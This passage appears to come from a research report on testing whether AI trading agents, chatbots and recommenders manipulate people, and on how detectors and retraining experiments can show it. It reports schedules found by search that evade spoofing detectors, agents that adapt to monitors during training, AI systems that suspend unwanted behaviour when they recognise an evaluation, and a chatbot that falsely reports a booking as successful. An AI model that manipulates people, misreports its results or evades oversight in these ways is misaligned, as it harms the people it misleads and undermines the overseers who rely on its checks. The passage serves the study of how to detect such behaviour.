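| Haiku 5.5 | Task only | 2 of 120 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Task and reminder | 1 of 120 |

In the other sessions, a gate checked each order before it reached the market. These sessions produced no alerts, but the gate rejected any order that would have caused a self-match, so the absence of alerts is not evidence that the models traded more carefully. The strictest gate also reduced Sonnet's trading on both sides by about 15%.

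The lack of spoofing alerts is mildly reassuring about these two models, but it is weak evidence about agents trained on trading profit. The researchers did not train the models in this market, and neither model could learn over many sessions that misleading orders are profitable. In some sessions, prices did not respond to the order book, so misleading orders could gain nothing. Only 300 market-making sessions ran without a gate, and even if those sessions were independent, finding no spoofing in them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

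Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design trading schedules that would profit from misleading orders without raising alerts. It declined in all 240 rounds.

### A detector that caught every searched schedule

The researchers then used a search program to try many order schedules. It favoured those that gained from how prices respond to visible orders and penalised those that raised alerts. The researchers ran 24 searches under different market conditions and controls, and tested the best schedule from each in 100 new sessions. The hand-written rules raised no alerts in any of the 2,400 sessions.

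They also tried two other detectors. One used the ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades. The other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Its seven features included how much of the displayed quantity the trader cancelled, how soon, and how often the trader cancelled just after trading on the opposite side.

| Detector | Large market maker: sessions flagged | Four other legitimate programs: sessions flagged | Searched schedules: sessions flagged |
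|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 1,816 of 2,400 |
| Learned detector | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

The learned detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the detector recognises a style of trading, whether or not that trading moves prices or misleads anyone. It had trained on 600 sessions of schedules from the same family as those it was tested on. Its most heavily weighted feature was a trading habit that all those schedules shared and the legitimate programs lacked, because of how the researchers had written them. The detector also flagged the six of the 24 winning schedules that gained nothing from the price response.

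All of its false alerts were about the large market maker, which often replaces its quotes. A legitimate trader that cancels many orders for ordinary reasons resembles a spoofer on several of the seven features.

### Why most alerts would be false

Flagging 15% of a legitimate trader's sessions may sound tolerable for a detector that misses nothing. How useful the alerts are, however, depends on how common manipulation is. If b is the share of sessions that are manipulative, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, then

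share of alerts that are correct = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 sessions by large market makers, and one in 1,000 is manipulative. The detector catches all 100 manipulative sessions, but it also flags 15% of the other 99,900, which is 14,985. Only 100 of the 15,085 alerts are correct, or about 0.7%. If one session in 100 were manipulative, still only about 6% of alerts would be correct.

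The result also depends on who is trading. Across the five legitimate programs in the test, the detector flagged 15 of 500 sessions, or 3%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were manipulative, about 3% of alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 1,000 legitimate sessions, and a test with 500 is too small to confirm a rate that low.

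Repeated alerts about the same trader are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem, because a legitimate market maker's usual way of quoting may set them off day after day. It would set off three in a row only about 0.3% of the time if false alerts came at random. An investigator would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as whether prices moved after the large orders and whether the trader benefited.

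### When traders adapt to the detector

Detectors also become less effective when traders adapt to them. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) models this contest between manipulation and detection. For example, in TradeGauntlet, Nandi and colleagues replayed some of the schedules on real price movements from 2012, and the hand-written rules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, depending on the setting. After a new search using real prices, the rules raised alerts in only 3 or 4 of 30 periods.

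A detector that traders can avoid may still make manipulation less profitable. In one of the three settings, the new schedules reduced the gain from the price response by about 70%, although in another the gain hardly changed. A further search for schedules that avoided alerts from all three detectors at once found none, but it covered only one family of schedules.

A learning agent can adapt to a detector without anyone planning it. If a firm penalises alerts during training, or keeps retraining an algorithm until the alerts stop, it favours any profitable behaviour that the detector doesn't flag, including both honest trading and manipulation that the detector misses. As with Byrd's guided traders, a detector that wasn't used to train the algorithm or choose between versions would be a better check.

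### What an alert and its absence show

An alert shows that a trader's orders matched a pattern, but not why the trader placed them or whether they misled anyone. Li and colleagues sort further evidence into three levels. At the lowest, messages or requests fit the suspected scheme. At the next, balances or positions also change as the scheme would predict. At the highest, another participant suffers a loss or cannot sell, and investigators can attribute this to the scheme. The researchers' own records did not connect each request to the change it caused, so a balance that changed at the right moment did not prove that a request had caused the change.

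When there is no alert, the trader may have behaved honestly, the detector may have missed something, or the controls may have made the alert impossible. For example, if the usual quantity at the best price is 10 lots, one gate in TradeGauntlet limits a trader's waiting orders to 20 lots on each side, while one of the rules raises an alert only at 30. With the gate in place, no trading by the agent can trigger that alert. A log that includes rejected orders is more informative because it records what the agent tried to do.

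Even a complete log records only what happened. To tell whether an agent placed a large order because of its effect on other traders, we need to know what the agent would have done if those traders had ignored such orders. This usually takes an experiment.

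## Testing whether influence is what the agent is exploiting

An experimenter can change how other people respond to an agent and see whether the agent still learns to act the same way. Suppose a trading program learns to place large orders and soon cancel them. If it would also have learned this in a market where nobody looked at its orders, misleading other traders doesn't explain the habit. If it wouldn't have, the other traders' response is part of the explanation. The experimenter can draw either conclusion without finding a goal inside the program.

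### Defining intent by behaviour

In their work on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates systematic manipulation from manipulation that happens by chance, such as during exploration. They make no claim about what the system experiences, and acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what counts as planning.

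Some of the definitions they review would be hard to apply. Ashton's, which draws on criminal law, requires that the system had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An investigator would need the system's model of the world to check foresight and its utility function to check benefit. Many systems have no readable model of the world, and the seller with two running averages foresees nothing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) nevertheless recommended similar criteria for interpreting "purposefully manipulative" in a draft of the Act.

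Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a definition that an experimenter can test. In their account, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability

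0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If somebody moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, a mouse with time to learn this would choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The mouse needs time to learn, and so does a trading program, which can't adapt once its developers freeze its policy. By this definition, the frozen program is usually not an agent, but the program together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before the system settles on a policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards. An experimenter using their definition doesn't need to know the system's objective, but must be able to change how the environment responds and then retrain the system.

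*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for which outcomes an agent intends. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payout, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance were certain to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

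Ward and colleagues' main definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility. They also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. This test requires only control over the outcome and a way to observe the agent's response. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every change and switches only when it gains by doing so, but acknowledge that real systems may not fit this description.

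The video game CoinRun shows why it matters whether the experimenter tests a frozen policy or retrains it. An agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by the behavioural test it wasn't running to get the coin. Yet reward for reaching the coin had taught it to run there, and agents trained with coins in varied places learned to go to the coin instead. If an agent may have discovered manipulation through reward, we need to know what taught it to behave that way. Retraining shows this, whereas testing the frozen policy shows only what the agent responds to now.

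### Cutting the belief channel

An experimenter who can retrain the agent can combine both kinds of test:

1. Choose the suspect behaviour, such as sending a signal, and record how often the agent does it and how much reward it earns.
2. Keep the task the same, but stop the behaviour from changing what the audience believes.
3. Run the frozen policy under these conditions and measure how much reward it loses.
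4. Train new copies of the agent from the same starting point under these conditions.
5. Train other new copies with the normal audience, as a control.
6. Compare how often the two groups learn the suspect behaviour.

The experimenter could do the second step in several ways. A simulated exchange could hide the agent's orders from other traders but still let those orders fill. The experimenter could also replace the audience with one that ignores the orders, as the zero-intelligence traders do. With Byrd's posting agent, the experimenter could shuffle the tones of the posts before the reader saw them. The reader would still see a similar mix of positive and negative posts, but the agent's choice of tone would no longer affect the reader's trades.

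For a chatbot trained on approval, the experimenter could change what the rater knows. In Williams and colleagues' booking conversations, a rater who could see the booking tool's error would not believe the chatbot's false claim that the booking succeeded, so the rater should no longer approve of it.

Testing for opponent shaping requires a different intervention, because the shaper gains from how the other agent learns. The experimenter would freeze the other agent's policy, which removes LOLA's shaping term, but let that agent keep observing and responding.

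The test should remove only the influence in question. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can either match a user's taste for comedy or drama, or show addictive content that everyone watches. Both policies earn the full reward of 1. With a user who watches only what matches their taste, the matching policy still earns 1, but the addictive one earns 0. If the user ignored all recommendations, both policies would earn 0 and the test could not distinguish them.

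Taking away one of the agent's actions, as Byrd did with the learner that couldn't cancel orders, shows whether the agent benefits from that action. It doesn't show whether the benefit depends on anyone's beliefs, so it can't replace cutting the channel. Removing the herd, as in the reduced model by Zhou and colleagues, is closer to the test described here.

### Measuring the lost reward

The third step gives a simple measure of how much the frozen policy gains from its audience:

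D = reward with a responsive audience − reward with an unresponsive audience

If D is positive, the policy earns more because the audience responds. But the agent may have learned the behaviour for another reason, with the audience's response as a side effect. Two sellers illustrate the difference. The first, from the earlier example, pays 1 to send a false message that raises the price from 10 to 13 half the time. The second sends the same message at the same cost, but the message also books a delivery van, which saves the seller 2 whatever the buyers believe.

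| | First seller | Second seller |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for signalling when buyers respond half the time | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Reward for signalling when buyers ignore it | 9 | 11 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward for staying silent | 10 | 10 |
| Frozen policy, with buyers who ignore it | Keeps signalling | Keeps signalling |
| Retrained policy, with buyers who ignore it | Stays silent | Signals |

Both sellers gain 1.5 from the buyers' response, and both frozen policies keep signalling after the channel is cut, so only retraining distinguishes them. The first seller learns to stay silent, because without gullible buyers a message costs 1 and earns nothing. The second still learns to signal, because signalling gets it the van. The second seller's buyers overpay just as much, so a regulator might still want to stop its messages, but the seller did not need to exploit the buyers' beliefs to learn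 to send them.

Ward and colleagues' test gives the same answer for the first seller, but it gives the seller the benefit of the signal whether or not it signals, rather than taking that benefit away. If buyers paid 13 half the time whether or not they got a message, the seller would earn 11.5 by staying silent and 10.5 by signalling, so it would again do better to stay silent.

D can also mask exploitation, because it adds up the gains and losses from everything the audience learns from the agent. Suppose a trader gains 2 from misleading orders but loses 3 because its honest orders reveal what it plans to buy. D is −1 if the experimenter hides all the trader's orders, but 2 if the experimenter hides only the misleading ones.

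### When the test misses exploitation

An agent may keep a habit after the conditions that produced it have changed. Suppose the first seller continues training instead of starting again, and has sent 1,000 signals with an average reward of 10.5. Each signal to unresponsive buyers now earns 9, but the average doesn't fall to 10 until the seller has sent another 500. An experimenter who stopped after 300 would wrongly conclude that the buyers' response had nothing to do with the signals. Starting from a fresh copy avoids this, as long as the copy hasn't learned the habit elsewhere. A language model may have learned manipulative phrases from human text before anyone rewarded it, and could keep using them in both groups.

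The learner may also be unable to find the strategy again. If the control copies never learn to signal, the absence of signalling in the other group is uninformative. If six in ten control copies learn to signal, one silent copy trained with unresponsive buyers is weak evidence, since 40% of copies would be silent anyway. Five silent copies out of five would be stronger evidence, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if the buyers' unresponsiveness made no difference.

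An agent may also have more than one way to gain from the same action. A false order might mislead both market makers and trend followers, and misleading either group might be enough to make the order profitable. If the experimenter makes only the market makers ignore the order, the agent will still learn to place it. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for several reasons by fixing sets of outcomes together, but they say checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

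D is an average, so, like average ratings, it can hide manipulation that works on only a few users. Suppose a chatbot gains 3 points of reward from each of the 2% of users it can manipulate, and nothing from the rest. D is then 0.06. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5, the experimenter would need about 5,000 conversations in each condition for this difference to be twice its standard error. Among the users the chatbot can manipulate, D would be 3, and a handful of conversations would reveal it. But the experimenter would have to know which users to examine, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot could identify them by a trait as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

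The formal procedure in *Discovering Agents* can miss an agent that has influence over how another adapts. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first agent's reward depends only on what the second agent does, and the second adapts to the first agent's policy. The first agent could profit by choosing a policy that leads the second to adapt in its favour, as an opponent shaper does. The procedure misses the first agent because it assumes that agents don't plan this way. Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems learn to use this kind of influence.

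### When the test accuses the wrong agent

An honest seller would also fail this test. A seller that pays to announce large orders, and does so only when they are real, will stop once buyers ignore the announcements. It exploits its influence in the sense used here, but it misleads nobody. To find out whether the influence is manipulative, the experimenter also has to vary whether a large order is actually coming. If the seller sends the message just as often when no order is coming, and buyers would pay less if they knew that, the message is misleading.

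Cutting the channel can also make the whole task harder to learn. Retrained agents may then stop signalling only because they do the whole task badly. Similarly, some of Heath's agents avoided cheating but seldom completed the task. The experimenter should check that the retrained agents still perform the rest of the task about as well as the control group.

A test meant to fix one outcome can change other things too. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 French instructions for making the explosive C-4 and asked for an English translation, which it provided. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may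 have given the model information about what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

This problem is especially serious for language models, because experimenters usually hold an outcome fixed by describing it in the prompt. In a simulated market, the experimenter can change the audience without telling the agent. But an audience that ignores the order book may produce different prices, and the agent may respond to those prices rather than to its loss of influence. Franklin and colleagues also point to AI systems that learned to recognise an evaluation and suspend their unwanted behaviour until it was over.

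Some researchers object to the vocabulary of intent. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". They answer that a definition based on behaviour gives such words a precise and testable meaning. But they concede that it may ascribe intent to any system that adapts, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A regulator can use the result of the retraining test whether or not it describes the program as having intent. If a program learns to place misleading orders only when other traders respond to them, preventing that response or withholding credit for it should remove the behaviour.

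### Tests with human audiences

Experimenters can weaken an agent's influence by making people harder to mislead. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled the model's manipulative tactics, explained them and revealed the incentives behind them. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

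This kind of warning greatly weakens the belief channel, so an experimenter could use it to estimate D with real users. But it may also have made participants discount good advice, since those who saw the disclosures judged the model less reliable and its advice less actionable. The experiment also can't show whether reward would teach a model to manipulate people, because the researchers had given the model its hidden objective. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on ratings from people who see such disclosures and another on ratings from people who don't.

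*TourMart* (2026) audits travel agents built from language models for commission steering, in which an agent pushes customers towards offers that pay it more. It measures steering with paired comparisons. To estimate how much of the effect depends on customers' perceptions of an offer's fit, trustworthiness, risk and urgency, it sets the weight of each perception to zero. This could show, for example, that an agent's messages work mainly by making an offer seem urgent. The audit also checks the messages for faults such as refusals and invalid output, to avoid mistaking malfunctions for steering. It doesn't show whether the agent learned to steer from a reward.

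### How much influence is available

On a deployed service, an outsider can often measure how much influence a company has without knowing how it uses that influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this:

performative power = the largest average change in participants that any of the firm's possible actions would cause

Suppose a video site could introduce either of two rankings. One would change the time its users spend on political videos by an average of 5 minutes a week, and the other by 20. If these are its only options, its performative power over that viewing is 20 minutes a week, the larger of the two changes. An experiment that tried only the first ranking would find 5, so testing a single action gives a lower bound. The investigator doesn't need to know what the site is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds.

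Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues compare a model trained on existing data with the best model the firm could choose if it took its own influence into account:

loss of the ordinary model ≤ loss of the best steering model + 4LP

If a firm's performative power is 0.01 and the loss can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the data, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.04. In a simple market model, the ability to personalise decisions increases a firm's performative power, while competition can reduce it to zero. However, only an upper limit on performative power can show that a firm has little to gain from steering, and experiments with a few actions provide lower limits.

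In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a lower limit on live search engines. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before showing them. Rearranging the results took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice, and the extension never stored what people searched for. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

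People clicked on Google's first result 43% of the time in the usual order, but only 24% of the time when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third result instead reduced its share by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger when advertisements and shopping boxes accompanied the drop in position. On searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, this combination reduced clicks on the first result by 66%.

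This is strong evidence that search engines can redirect their users' attention, at least among the study's participants, whom the researchers recruited personally. But it isn't evidence that Google trained its ranking to exploit this. A search engine designed only to put the most useful page first would have the same power, because its users would also click mostly on whatever came first. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect works through beliefs. People may click the first result because they trust the engine to rank the best page first, or simply because they see it first.

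The clicks show how a ranking could reinforce itself without any plan to influence users. In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. A system that learned from those clicks would find support for the order it had already chosen. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so its order also seemed to reflect real differences in relevance.

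### Who could run the full test

A trading firm is well placed to test its own algorithm because it has the training code and can simulate a market. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated traders respond to the order book. If they are harder to fool than real traders, the control copies might never learn to mislead them.

Social media companies have the access needed to run such tests but little reason to publish the results. They can change a ranking for randomly chosen users without telling them, measure the effects with internal data, and retrain the algorithm. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that platform-run experiments concentrate this ability within the companies, while independent researchers can see less and may conflict with platform policies. Carroll and colleagues add that companies rarely let outsiders test for manipulation, because a positive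 finding would damage their reputation. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm in 2023, it left out the model weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for such an audit.

Outsiders can still test how a deployed system treats different users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, explains the usual method. Auditors design profiles with particular interests and habits, have bots or people use the platform to match, and record what it recommends. Such audits can independently check the audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. They could also reveal whether a recommender singles out users who seem vulnerable. But bots can't show whether recommendations change beliefs, because they have none, and auditors who see the recommendations may still not know what reward produced them.

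Browser extensions let researchers change what real users see. An extension could hide a suspect kind of post from half of its volunteers and measure how much less time they spent on the platform than the other half. This would approximate D for the frozen algorithm, using time on the platform as a proxy for the company's true reward. Even if the platform kept learning from the volunteers' behaviour, they would be too small a share of its users to retrain the algorithm.

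Live experiments can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In one case, researchers posted undisclosed AI-generated comments in the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, whose moderators reported the experiment as unauthorised. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension that avoids this by showing invented content only to participants and keeping certain responses to it from reaching Reddit. Researchers must still decide what to tell participants and when. Because the content can't influence anyone else, such an experiment can't measure effects that spread from one user to another.

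A regulator or independent auditor could choose the suspect behaviour and the way to cut the channel, and the company could then train both groups of copies on its own machines and hand over the results. For a large model, repeating only the final stage of training, where approval or engagement enters the reward, might be enough. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many copies to train and what difference between the groups would count as evidence, since a company that could choose these afterwards might keep training new copies until the difference disappeared.
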